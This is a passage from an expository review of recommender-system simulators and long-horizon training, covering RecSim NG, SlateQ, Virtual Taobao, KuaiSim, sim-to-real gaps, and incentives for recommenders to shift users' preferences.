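The best policy depends on τ and β, so drawing conclusions about real people requires estimating both parameters. The first RecSim had no tools for this, though its developers were already working on ways to fit user models to logs. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) presented a redesigned platform that can estimate such parameters.

RecSim NG can calculate how probable a recorded sequence of recommendations and responses is under a given user model. It can also calculate how a small change to one of the model's parameters would affect that probability. A fitting program can therefore adjust the parameters step by step until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible.

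Latent state makes this harder because the logs don't contain it. One solution is *expectation-maximisation*, which samples plausible values for the missing state, given the recorded behaviour and the current parameters. It then adjusts the parameters to make the completed histories more probable, and repeats both steps many times.

The RecSim NG team tested this on simulated users with fixed interests. A user's satisfaction tended to rise when the best item on a slate suited her better than the best item on the previous slate, and to fall when it suited her less. Users differed in how sensitive they were to these changes. Dissatisfied users were more likely to pick nothing. The fitting program recovered the true parameters, but it had two advantages it would lack with real logs: the users behaved according to the kind of model it was fitting, and their satisfaction was directly observable.

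Even a correct model may be impossible to fit if the old policy showed little variety. In the example with β = 0.7, suppose the logs come from a policy that always showed chocolate. A user with τ = 0.01 and μ_C = 5 and a user with τ = 0.25 and μ_C = 8.1 both settle at a mean log viewing time of 2.46. No amount of this data can distinguish them, so the platform would have to show some kale to find out which user it has. The difference matters because, if μ_K is 4 for both, constant chocolate is the better diet for the first user and constant kale is better for the second.

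### The case for a long horizon

A myopic policy always shows chocolate, because chocolate brings more immediate engagement at every level of satisfaction. In the 2019 experiment's model, this policy would lower satisfaction to 0.08 and yield engagement of 0.61 per recommendation. The two-to-one mixture yields more than four times as much engagement and leaves the user far more satisfied. The recommender doesn't have to look far ahead to do better than the myopic policy. For a user who has been shown only chocolate, replacing a single chocolate with kale is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.61.

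This is a serious argument against making recommenders myopic to stop them from changing people. A myopic recommender has no incentive to steer users towards tastes that yield more clicks, but it also has no incentive to avoid content they will regret. The long-horizon policy in this model changes users' satisfaction with the service but not their tastes. The choice rule is the same at every level of satisfaction, so a satisfied user is just as likely to pick chocolate over kale as a dissatisfied one.

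*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) supports the argument with a different model, in which users can become less engaged with a platform. In this model too, the content with the highest immediate reward isn't necessarily the best for keeping users engaged.

Ie and colleagues also cite a study of real users by Wilhelm and colleagues (2018), in which more varied YouTube recommendations produced slow, lasting changes in engagement. Together with the advertising studies mentioned earlier, the study suggests that what a platform shows today can affect how people use it months later.

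But these effects may be much slower on real platforms than in the model. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy's influence on real users can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. In their simulation, half of an item's effect on exposure is gone after about seven recommendations, so a learner that succeeds in the simulation could still miss the effect on a real platform.

*Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) reports contrary evidence. The researchers trained recommenders on standard user-review data sets and varied the discount factor from 0 to 0.99. The more weight the recommenders put on future rewards, the less total reward they collected. The researchers suspect that these data sets contain hardly any long-term effects. This is a good reason to distrust claims about long-horizon methods that rest on review data. It is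 weaker evidence about people, because a fixed set of old reviews can't show how someone would have responded to months of different recommendations.

The argument for long horizons depends most on the assumption that regret reduces engagement. In the chocolate-and-kale model, a user who has had too much chocolate watches less, which hurts the platform as well as her. If chocolate were habit-forming instead, having more of it might make her watch more, even as she became unhappier. A long-horizon policy would then earn additional reward for serving chocolate, and could harm her more than a myopic policy would.

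Platforms could avoid relying on this assumption by measuring more directly what people value. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends designing recommenders around people's considered, forward-looking preferences. A platform might ask users to state these preferences, survey them, or use indicators of quality that they have selected. In the chocolate-and-kale model, this would mean rewarding the recommender for s itself. Recommending only kale would then be best for any positive τ, even 0.01.

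## SlateQ: training on users whose interests follow what they watch

SlateQ is a method for training recommenders that show several items at once. Researchers at Google and YouTube published it in 2019 and tested it on simulated users whose interest in a topic changes when they watch a video about it. In the chocolate-and-kale model, recommendations affected how long users watched but not which items they preferred. In the SlateQ simulation, recommendations also affect what users choose later, so a long-horizon policy can gain by changing users' interests.

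### One value per item

Q-learning treats every possible slate as a separate action and has to learn a value for each. On YouTube, one part of the system picks a few hundred candidate videos for each visit and another ranks them. Three hundred candidates can form more than a billion billion slates of ten, even ignoring order. A recommender could never try them all, and even if it had all their values, it would still have to find the best slate within tens of milliseconds.

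Ie and colleagues avoid this by learning a value for each item instead. Let Q̄(s, i) be the engagement that the recommender can expect, now and later, once a user in state s has picked item i. The value of slate A is then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i),

where the sum runs over the items on the slate and a "null item", which stands for picking nothing. In other words, the value of a slate is the average of its items' long-term values, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one. The choice model supplies these chances, and most platforms already have something close to one in their click predictions.

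The formula assumes that the user picks at most one item from a slate, and that the reward and her next state depend only on the item she picks. The first assumption suits YouTube, where people play one video at a time and the system logs a return to the slate as a separate event. Ie and colleagues admit that an unplayed video might still make the user curious, but they treat the second assumption as a reasonable simplification. The second assumption would be a poor fit for a news feed that influences readers through headlines they never click.

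One of the paper's examples, with the values converted to minutes, applies the formula to slates of two. Each item has a *pull*, and the user picks it with probability equal to its pull divided by the total pull. Picking nothing has a pull of 1 and a value of 0. Item a has a pull of 2 and a long-term value of 8 minutes. Items b₁ and b₂ each have a pull of 1 and a long-term value of 10 minutes. If the slate contains a and b₁, the user picks a half the time and b₁ a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 minutes. If it contains b₁ and b₂, the user picks each a third of the time, so the slate is worth about 6.7 minutes. The better slate leaves out a, the item with the highest pull, because a would take clicks from items worth more.

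A *top-k* rule, which ranks items by pull times value, gets this wrong. It scores item a at 16 and the others at 10, so it puts item a on the slate. A *greedy* rule, which rescores the remaining items after each addition, makes the same mistake. Ie and colleagues show that linear programming finds the best slate exactly, in time that grows polynomially with the number of items.

SlateQ learns item values with either SARSA or Q-learning. After each pick, both methods move the chosen item's value towards the engagement just received plus the value of the next slate. SARSA uses the slate that the recommender actually showed next, so it measures the value of the current policy. Q-learning uses the best slate that the recommender could have shown.

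### Interests, quality and a time budget

The simulation has twenty topics. Fourteen are low quality, with average quality spread evenly between −3 and 0, and six are high quality, with averages between 0 and 3. Every video has one topic and lasts 4 units of time, and its quality varies randomly around the topic's average. A user's interest in each topic is a number between −1 and 1. The simulator draws it at random when the session starts, so users are no more likely to be interested in high-quality topics than in low-quality ones.

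At each step the recommender receives ten candidate videos and shows three. It also receives the user's interests and the quality of each video. The user sees only the topics, so she chooses by interest and learns a video's quality by watching it. *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version of the paper, gives her probability of choosing a video as her interest in it divided by her total interest in the three videos shown. This can't be the complete rule, because negative interests would produce negative probabilities.

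Each user has a budget of 200 units of time, which the recommender can't see. Passing over a slate uses 0.5 units. Watching a video of quality L uses

4 − (0.9/3.4) × 4 × L,

or about 4 − 1.06L. A video of quality 2 therefore uses up 1.9 units and one of quality −2 uses up 6.1, although both last 4. If the user never passed over a slate, her budget would cover 106 videos of quality 2 but only 33 of quality −2. Ie and colleagues adopted this rule so that a long-horizon policy would have something to gain.

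Watching a video also changes the user's interest in its topic. According to the paper's description, the interest moves by a fraction y = 0.3 of the distance to the nearer extreme, so strong likes and dislikes change less than neutral interests. An interest of I rises with probability (1 + I)/2 and otherwise falls.

Suppose a user's interest in science is 0.5 and she watches a science video of quality 2. Her interest changes by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, rising to 0.65 with probability 0.75 or falling to 0.35 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.575. Her remaining budget drops from 200 to 198.1.

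The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this description. It gives the change as

Δ = (−y|I| + y) · −I,

which is −0.075 when I is 0.5. The "positive" change, with its probability of 0.75, would then lower her interest in science to 0.425. A neutral interest would never change at all, though the text says that neutral interests change most. The formula probably contains a misprint, so the exact size of the steps in the experiments is uncertain.

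If the description is right, a user's interest I in a topic changes by 0.3(1 − |I|)I on average, which is positive for topics she likes and negative for topics she dislikes. A recommender can therefore strengthen a mild liking, but repeatedly getting her to watch something she dislikes will tend to make her dislike it more.

### Did the recommender steer or match?

Suppose science has a quality of 2, celebrity gossip has a quality of −2, and the user's interest in each is 0.5. Each time she watches science instead of gossip, she saves 4.2 units of her budget, enough for two more science videos. If her choices follow the logit rule, raising her interest in science to 0.65 increases the chance that she chooses science over gossip from 50% to 54%. A policy that raises this interest early can benefit from it for the rest of the session.

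The policy can also get longer sessions without changing the user's interests. It can leave gossip off the slate, or learn which of the six good topics the user already likes, which will be about three if starting interests are random. These are also the topics in which the user's interest is easiest to strengthen, so a slate of science videos can both serve an existing interest and increase it.

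Ie and colleagues say they want to study how their methods "learn to influence user interests". In the RecSim paper, they describe users' interests as shifting towards better topics if the recommender learns which topics have more long-term value. But the published results cover only viewing, video quality and, in one comparison, click rates. They include neither users' interests at the start and end of a session nor a run in which interests stayed fixed, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from changing interests and how much from matching them better.

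The table shows the main results, each averaged over 5,000 simulated users. The last column comes from a separate test in which the method assumed the wrong choice model.

| Policy | Viewing per session | Average video quality | Viewing per session, wrong choice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | −0.59 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k | 166.3 | −0.54 | 163.6 |
| SARSA, top-k | 168.4 | −0.49 | 166.8 |
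| Q-learning, top-k | 168.4 | −0.49 | 166.5 |
| Q-learning, exact slates | 174.6 | −0.31 | 167.6 |

The best long-horizon policy produced 5% more viewing than the myopic one. The paper also reports that one policy's improvement over random slates was 105.6% greater than the myopic policy's, which amounts to 4.5% more total viewing than the myopic policy produced.

These gains are small compared with what the simulation seems to allow. If all topics are equally common, a recommender that ignored interests and always showed the three candidates from the best topics would lead users to watch videos with an average quality above 1. If users accepted its slates 58% of the time, as they do random slates, a session would contain roughly 260 units of viewing, even if nobody's interests changed. Either the trained policies missed most of the benefit of showing better topics, or the simulation differed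 from its description. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that the policies had learned to steer interests.

Ie and colleagues also compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning, which had to learn a separate value for each of 1,140 combinations of topics. Ordinary Q-learning took about six times as long to train and reached 164.2 units, against 170.7 for a SlateQ policy trained with SARSA. Users under ordinary Q-learning watched slightly better videos, but the conference paper shows that they accepted only 57% of slates, against 71% for SlateQ. SlateQ's advantage in this comparison therefore came from more frequent clicks. Users may have clicked more because SlateQ showed them topics they already liked or because it strengthened their interest in those topics.

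### Users who choose differently

In the test with the wrong choice model, the simulated users read each slate from top to bottom, paying less attention to each successive item, and stopped when they picked something. SlateQ still assumed that they compared all the items at once. It beat the myopic policy anyway, but the lead of the version with exact slates fell from 5% to 2.4%, while that of the simpler SARSA version grew from 1.3% to 2%.

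Ie and colleagues suggest that SARSA may be less affected by a wrong choice model because it uses the model only to calculate averages. Q-learning also uses the model to pick the best slate during training, so it can exploit the model's mistakes. The evidence is weak, since with top-k slates the two methods tied under the correct model and differed by 0.3 units under the wrong one.

The test changed how users chose but not the rules for budgets and interests, so it couldn't detect errors in those rules.

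### Three weeks on YouTube

The team trained a new policy on YouTube's own data instead of deploying its simulated policy there. This is the more modest of the two uses of simulators that Aouali and colleagues describe. The new policy used SARSA and top-k slates. It kept the production system's network design and input features, but estimated long-term engagement instead of predicting immediate engagement.

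Visits to the YouTube homepage can be hours or weeks apart, so the team discounted future engagement by elapsed time rather than by the number of recommendations. It also counted engagement only up to N days, without disclosing N.

For three weeks, a small share of users received the new recommendations, while a control group received recommendations from the existing myopic system. The new policy consistently produced more engagement, and the difference was statistically significant. The text doesn't give the size of the increase, but in the conference paper, the chart of daily results has an axis running from 0.2% to 1.2%, which suggests a gain of around 1% or less.

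This is good evidence that the method works at scale, since the control was a highly optimised commercial system. It doesn't show whether the method changed anyone's interests, because the team reported only engagement.

### Better content or different tastes

There is a reasonable case for steering the simulated users. Only the recommender can assess a video's quality before they watch it. Their interests start out random and change with every video they watch, under any policy. A recommender that strengthens their interest in good topics spares them disappointing videos, so they stay longer.

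But the simulation leaves out the main objection. It defines satisfaction as

S = (1 − α)I + αL,

where I is the user's interest in the video and L is its quality, and Ie and colleagues set α to 1. Interest then has no effect on satisfaction, and someone who dislikes opera enjoys a good opera video exactly as much as an opera lover does. If α were 0.5, a video of quality 2 would give the opera lover a satisfaction of 1.5 and the other user 0.5. With α at 1, replacing a user's tastes costs her nothing, so the simulation can't show whether she has lost something she valued.

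SlateQ's simulator also gives each video a single quality score that applies to everyone. Real platforms have no such score and usually rely on engagement. If a topic kept people watching because it made them angry, SlateQ would rate it as highly as one that kept them watching because it was good.

Ie and colleagues treat influence over interests as a benefit and don't discuss whether users would agree to it. Another Google researcher, Minmin Chen, openly described a similar aim for Reinforce, a different YouTube recommender. She told a conference that "we can really lead the users towards a different state", according to the British magazine New Statesman, which took the quotation from the *New York Times*. The magazine found this sinister, though it described the system as one that would expand users' tastes and so keep them on the site longer. Many people would welcome wider tastes, but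 whether they would welcome these particular changes depends on what they would have wanted otherwise. Later researchers tried to account for this in their measures of unwanted shift.

### Long-horizon training in 2025 and 2026

Large platforms now use long-horizon methods on live traffic, though *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes short-term prediction as still common in the industry. It also describes an alternative for audio recommendations, which adds a "stickiness" score that forecasts how strong a listening habit the user will form with an item. The method's designers hypothesize that recommendations increase long-term satisfaction largely by fostering such habits, so they intend to change users' behaviour lastingly.

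The reported gains vary widely. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that assigns a value to the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test of about two months on 20% of users of the short-video platform Kuaishou, the method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *RecoMind* reports 15.8% more long watches and 3.7% more saved videos than a policy that looked one step ahead. These figures measure different outcomes on different platforms, so they don't show which method is better.

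Pinterest engineers tested a method that learns from rewards further along a user's path. The test ran on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports significant gains in engagement. *xMTF* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to combine predictions of likes, comments, viewing and other responses into one ranking score. It evaluates the result by daily watch time, which it treats as a reflection of users' overall satisfaction.

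A recommender can sometimes avoid items with bad long-term outcomes without a long-horizon objective. In an offline comparison, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) found that a policy trained on a session's total reward was less likely to retrieve such items than a model trained to predict the user's next interaction. But a model trained only on positive interactions also avoided them.

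Some newer systems have dropped SlateQ's assumptions. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025) cites a method that represents a whole slate as a point in a continuous space, so the recommender doesn't have to evaluate every combination of items. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes an online shopping system that builds each slate one item at a time and receives a single reward for the finished slate, on the grounds that feedback on a slate is hard to attribute to individual items. During training, the reward comes from a model fitted to past slates rather than from live customers, so simulator exploitation is possible too.

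## Virtual Taobao: policies that exploit errors in a learned customer model

RecSim and SlateQ use simulated users written by hand. A platform can also learn its simulated customers from records of real ones, then deploy the policy that does best with them. This is the ambitious use of simulators that Aouali and colleagues describe. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) tried it in *Virtual-Taobao* for the search engine of Taobao, one of the largest online shops. They found that a strong learning algorithm could do well with the simulated customers and badly with the real ones.

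### What the search engine controls

When a customer searches, the engine sorts the matching products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

The engine's action is a list of numbers that determines what the customer sees. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that this list has 27 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and that another 88 numbers describe the customer. They criticize the simulator because it never specifies actual products and because the engine's actions don't affect what the customer does in the next round. The simulator keeps no record of earlier pages except the page number, and once a customer buys or leaves, the engine moves on to a new one.

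As in RecoGym, a policy therefore can't gain by changing anyone's tastes. If it earns more in simulation than in the real shop, either the customer model is wrong or the real customers have changed since the platform collected its logs.

### Generating customers and their responses

The team ran a random policy in a live test on Taobao, collected about 400 million records, and used them in two training loops.

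The first loop generates customers, including their search requests. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns random numbers into a customer. The discriminator receives real and generated customers and scores how likely each is to be real. Training alternates between updating the generator so that its customers score higher and updating the discriminator so that it better separates real customers from generated ones.

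Shi and colleagues found that ordinary networks of this kind tend to produce only the most common customers. They therefore trained the generator to maximise

D(G(z)) + αH − βKL,

where D(G(z)) is the discriminator's score for a customer made from random numbers z. H is the entropy of the generated customer types, which is higher when the types are more varied. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix of types departs from the real mix. The team set α and β to 1.

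Suppose 70% of real customers are bargain hunters, 20% are regular buyers and 10% are big spenders. A generator that produced only bargain hunters would score 0 for entropy and lose 0.36 for divergence, while one that produced the real mix would score 0.80 for entropy and lose nothing. Together, though, these two terms are highest when each type's share is proportional to the square root of its real share, which gives 52%, 28% and 20%. The discriminator's score therefore has to move the mix back towards the real one. It seems to have done so well enough, since a million generated customers closely matched real ones in search category and purchasing power.

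The second loop, *multi-agent adversarial imitation learning*, trains a customer model, which produces the customers' responses, together with an imitation of the search engine. The generator supplies a customer, the imitation engine chooses an action, and the customer model buys, turns the page or leaves. After a batch of sessions, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the logged sessions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the customer model and the imitation engine, rewarding both for sessions that the discriminator scores as realistic. The loop repeats many times, and its final product is the customer model.

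Training the imitation engine as well is meant to help the customer model generalize to engines other than the logged one. The benefit is limited because the discriminator can compare sessions only with the logs. If the imitation engine tries an action that never occurs in the logs, the discriminator can reject the session for that reason alone. The customer model then learns little about how a real customer would have responded.

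The simulator reproduced the purchase rates of different kinds of customer and how these rates changed over a day. In the time-of-day test, the simulated engine followed the same random policy that had produced the logs, so the test checked the customer model under the conditions in which it was most likely to be right.

In a harder test, the team trained a policy on simulated customers learned from one day's records, then tried it on simulated customers learned from records a day, a week and a month later. They compared it with a policy trained on customers built by *behaviour cloning*, which learns to copy each recorded response separately. The second policy's advantage over a random policy shrank faster, and after a month it did worse than random. The test used no real customers, so it doesn't show how either policy would have done on Taobao itself.

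### Why a strong learner leaves the logs behind

The team then trained a new engine policy on the simulated customers. They noticed that the simulator behaved more like the real shop when the new policy resembled the old one. But a policy that resembles the old one can't improve on it much, so to get more reward, the learner has to try actions that the logs rarely contain. The customer model's predictions for those actions are mostly guesses, and some are far too high.

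This is another case of the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the learner improves. Suppose familiar actions lead to a purchase 10% of the time, and the customer model's estimates for them have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Rare actions lead to a purchase only 8% of the time, but their estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points. The learner tries some actions of each kind and keeps the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average results are as follows.

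| Actions tried of each kind | Highest estimate, familiar actions | Highest estimate, rare actions | Chance of choosing a rare action | True purchase rate of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1% | 9.1% | 28% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 78% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 10.3% | 13.0% | Nearly 100% | 8.0% |

When a learner tries more randomly drawn actions, its simulated results improve but its results in the real shop get worse. A real learner makes repeated small changes in whatever direction raises the simulated reward, which should lead it to the overestimates more efficiently than random draws would.

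Shi and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The limit keeps training stable but doesn't keep the policy close to the behaviour recorded in the logs, because many small updates can add up to a large change. Shi and colleagues name TRPO as an example of an algorithm powerful enough to overfit their simulator.

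### The action norm constraint

The obvious remedy is to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. Shi and colleagues wanted a method that would work even when nobody can reconstruct the old policy, as is often the case on a large platform. They noticed that most logged actions had a small *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the action. The *action norm constraint* reduces the reward for actions with a larger norm:

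r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ max{‖a‖ − μ, 0}).

Here r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, μ is the threshold above which the penalty applies, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. In the experiments, ρ was 1 and μ was 0.01, so a purchase after an action with a norm of 1 counts as about half a purchase. If the action consists of 27 numbers between −1 and 1, its norm can't exceed about 5.2, and at that norm a purchase counts as about a sixth of one.

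If the rare actions in the example have a norm of 1, the apparent purchase rate of the best of a hundred falls from 13.0% to 6.5%, and the learner correctly chooses a familiar action. But a rare action with a true purchase rate of 15% would also fall to 7.5%, so the learner would miss it. Like Jeunen and Goethals's pessimistic estimates, this protection rules out some real improvements.

The norm is also a crude measure of how unfamiliar an action is. Reversing the sign of every number in an action leaves its norm unchanged, so an action that never appears in the logs can have the same norm as one that appears thousands of times. The threshold is the same for all customers, although an action may be common for one kind of customer and never appear for another. Jeunen and Goethals's uncertainty term accounts for both problems, but computing it requires the features of every logged case, while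 computing the norm requires only the action.

The team tested the constraint on live customers by comparing a policy trained with it against one trained without it. The constrained policy sold more products, and their total value was higher throughout the test. The paper presents these results in a chart without numbers and doesn't report how the two policies scored in simulation, so readers can't tell how large the sim-to-real gap was or how much of it the constraint closed.

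Further live tests compared the constrained policy, which was trained in the simulator, with two policies that learned directly from the logs by regression. One copied the actions that had led to purchases. The other also moved away from actions that had not, and had its own small penalty for large actions. Customers bought something on 10.1% of pages under the constrained policy, compared with 9.6% under the first regression policy and 9.8% under the second, which are relative gains of about 5% and 3%. Both regression policies were simple, however, and neither was the search engine that Taobao normally used.

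### Training on many simulators

The action norm constraint keeps the policy's actions close to those in the logs. *Sim2Rec* (2023) instead trains the policy on a set of 15 simulators that differ in how users respond. A policy can exploit an error in one simulator, but this won't help much if the others don't share that error.

In the example, averaging 15 simulators with independent errors would cut the standard error for rare actions from 2 points to about 0.5. The best of a hundred rare actions would then appear to have a purchase rate of 9.3%, so the learner would choose a familiar action. Sim2Rec trains the policy to infer the type of user from their behaviour and adapt its recommendations accordingly, rather than simply averaging the simulators. If the real users resemble some of the simulated ones, the policy should adapt to them too.

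The variety helps only against errors that differ between simulators. If all 15 are trained on logs in which nobody received a very large discount, their predictions of how people would respond to one may all be wrong in the same way. *Sim2Rec* distinguishes *prediction errors*, which arise even in situations covered by the logs, from *extrapolation errors*, which arise outside the range of the logs, and reports that policies exploited both.

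The trained policy also worked on simulators that were not used in its training. In a seven-day live test, it achieved a 6.9% gain, compared with 0.1% for the baseline. The live result is more convincing because the training and test simulators may share errors. But seven days is a short time to judge a method designed for long-term engagement.

### Discounting unrealistic rewards

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) keeps a discriminator running while the recommender learns. The discriminator compares simulated sessions with logged ones, both to improve the user model, much as in Virtual Taobao, and to reduce the reward for simulated sessions that look unrealistic.

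The adjusted reward is the simulated reward multiplied by the discriminator's score. For a session still in progress, the program simulates several possible endings and averages their scores. A perfect discriminator would give a session the score

p/(p + g),

where p is its probability in the real data and g is its probability in the simulation. If the two are equal, the reward is halved. If the session is nine times as common in simulation as in reality, only a tenth of the reward remains. A policy that keeps steering simulated users into implausible sessions therefore earns less and less from them.

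Unlike the action norm, this score depends on the whole session, including the user's responses. But a policy that is truly better than the old one will also produce sessions unlike those in the logs. The discriminator can't distinguish sessions that are unfamiliar because the user model is wrong from those that are unfamiliar because the recommendations are new, so it penalizes real improvements along with false ones.

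The evidence is weaker than for Virtual Taobao, since Bai and colleagues ran no live test. In an artificial environment with 50 items, their method collected more reward than the alternatives under every type of log except the larger set from a random policy. They then used real shopping sessions to test how well each method reordered lists of products that customers had already seen. Their method was the best at placing clicked products in the top ten. It ranked a clicked product first 6.8% of the time, against 6.4% for the same kind of policy trained without a discriminator, but the margins of error overlap. A user model that only predicted clicks, with no recommendation policy, ranked a clicked product first 8.2% of the time.

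### KuaiSim: what the logs can and can't settle

Newer simulators model more of what users do. *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which is based on logs from the short-video platform Kuaishou, has three modules. The response module predicts clicks, long views, likes, comments and other reactions, and makes users less responsive to lists of similar videos. The leave module gives each user a limited amount of patience, which runs out faster when the recommendations are poor. The return module determines how many days pass before the user comes back.

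KuaiSim also draws its users from the data instead of generating them, so it can't invent implausible customers. Bernardi and colleagues warn that simulators based on logs can inherit the bias of the policy that collected them. KuaiSim's logs include videos that Kuaishou showed at random, which reduces that bias, but these showings can't cover every list or sequence of videos that a new policy might choose.

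Only part of KuaiSim's user model comes from the logs. The response module learns from recorded reactions, but the researchers set users' starting patience, how fast it falls and the point at which they leave. The return module calculates the chance that a user comes back the next day by adding three terms: one for the user, one for everyone, and one that rises with the reward from the recommendations. The researchers adjusted the term for everyone until the return times matched the real distribution. This match doesn't show that better recommendations bring people back sooner, because a simulator in which recommendations had no effect on return times could match it too. A long-horizon policy gets its extra reward by influencing when users leave and return, which are the parts of KuaiSim least supported by data.

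The printed algorithm for the leave module also does the opposite of what the text describes. It subtracts the reward from the user's patience, so better recommendations would make users leave sooner. If the code followed the printed version, a policy could lengthen sessions by recommending worse videos.

To validate KuaiSim, its developers rebuilt four older simulators on the same data and compared how well each predicted clicks. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so guessing scores 0.5. KuaiSim scored 0.723, Virtual Taobao 0.687, RecSim 0.684 and RecoGym 0.673. KuaiSim was modestly but clearly better at predicting responses to videos that people had already seen. This is weak evidence of how well it predicts responses to the unusual recommendations that a strong learning algorithm might try.

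The developers also trained the same learning algorithm in each simulator and took higher rewards as a sign of a better simulator. The average session reward was 10.1 for KuaiSim and 9.6 for Virtual Taobao. No real users were involved in measuring these rewards, and the paper doesn't make clear which simulator the developers used. If they tested each policy in the simulator it was trained in, an easily exploited simulator would look good. If they tested all the policies in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage.

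*Autonomous Information Seeking* recommends testing simulators themselves, including with targeted probes of their behaviour. A useful probe for a simulator like KuaiSim would be to show its simulated users the same video forty times and check that they lose interest.

### Measuring the gap

To measure how much a policy exploits a simulator, researchers need to know the policy's gain over a baseline both in simulation and with real users. Papers seldom report both. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a company can run only a few live tests at a time and that the results may not hold once conditions change.

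*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on the scores of a reward model, which predicts how good each recommendation is. Some of the recommender's offline scores improved, but a live test from 1 to 15 March found only small changes in engagement, none statistically significant. Errors in the reward model are a likely cause, though the test could also have missed a small real gain. A second version limited training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, which is similar to keeping a policy close to the logged data. In a later live test, this version increased the number of product categories that users saw and clicked.

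The best recent measurement that reports both simulated and live results is in *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The team took two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had compared in a live test, and compared them again on several simulators that use language models in place of customers. The simulated effect of changing the policy ranged from 0.4% to 71.3% of the live effect, depending on the simulator. For example, if the change had raised real purchases by 1%, the simulators would have predicted increases between 0.004% and 0.713%. The most accurate simulator was the one the team had trained with its own new method.

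All of these simulators understated the effect, whereas a policy that exploits a simulator gains more in simulation than in reality. The results probably differ because UserArena's two policies came from a production test and were not optimized against the simulated customers. A simulator that captures 71% of the difference between two such policies could still greatly overstate the gain from a policy trained on it. UserArena also covers only one pair of policies, so its best simulator might do much better or worse on another pair.

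*AlignUSER* (2026) uses a wider sample of 55 past live experiments on a food recommendation platform. For each strategy, it compares how many pages simulated and real users visited. It measures agreement by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the results. This suits a company that wants to know which strategy to try first, but a simulator that made every gain ten times too large could still get a perfect score.

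## Hidden incentives: how the training procedure decides whether users are changed

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that whether myopic training removes the incentive to steer users depends on the whole training procedure, not only on what each learner maximises. In the paper's simplest tests, myopic learners pursued immediate reward, as expected, when trained without any additional step. Many began to give up immediate reward for later reward when the training also periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best.

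### Changing the audience or changing its tastes

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, if a news recommender's choices drive some readers away, the recommender has changed its own audience. A crash-prediction program trained on summer data will also get unfamiliar inputs when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the snow.

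Some of these shifts are welcome. A collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Shifts are a problem when designers want a learner to get better at a task and it makes the task easier instead. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers, or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict.

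A service can end up with such readers in two ways. *Covariate shift* changes who uses the service. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. *Concept shift* changes what existing users want, so it includes induced preference shift. As evidence that this can happen, Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen a fake news story were more likely to believe it. They presume that interest in such stories rises along with belief.

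Site-wide averages can't distinguish a change in users' tastes from a change in who uses the site. Suppose half of a site's readers click partisan articles 10% of the time and the other half click them 30% of the time. If everyone in the first group leaves, the average rises from 20% to 30%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

### When an incentive is hidden

A learner has an incentive to adopt a behaviour if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A change in the training procedure can *reveal* the incentive, but the learner may still fail to act on it, perhaps because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard.

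Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, so a recommender may still change people's tastes by accident. The recommender also has no incentive to keep their tastes as they are. Krueger and colleagues often consider this an advantage, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

Engineers commonly hide these incentives by training on fixed logs. Krueger and colleagues worry that engineers who don't know which incentives their training procedure hides could reveal one by making a change that looks harmless.

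### A game against one's own past

To find out which procedures reveal incentives, the researchers built two very simple environments, which they call *unit tests* after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of software. One uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward.

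| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

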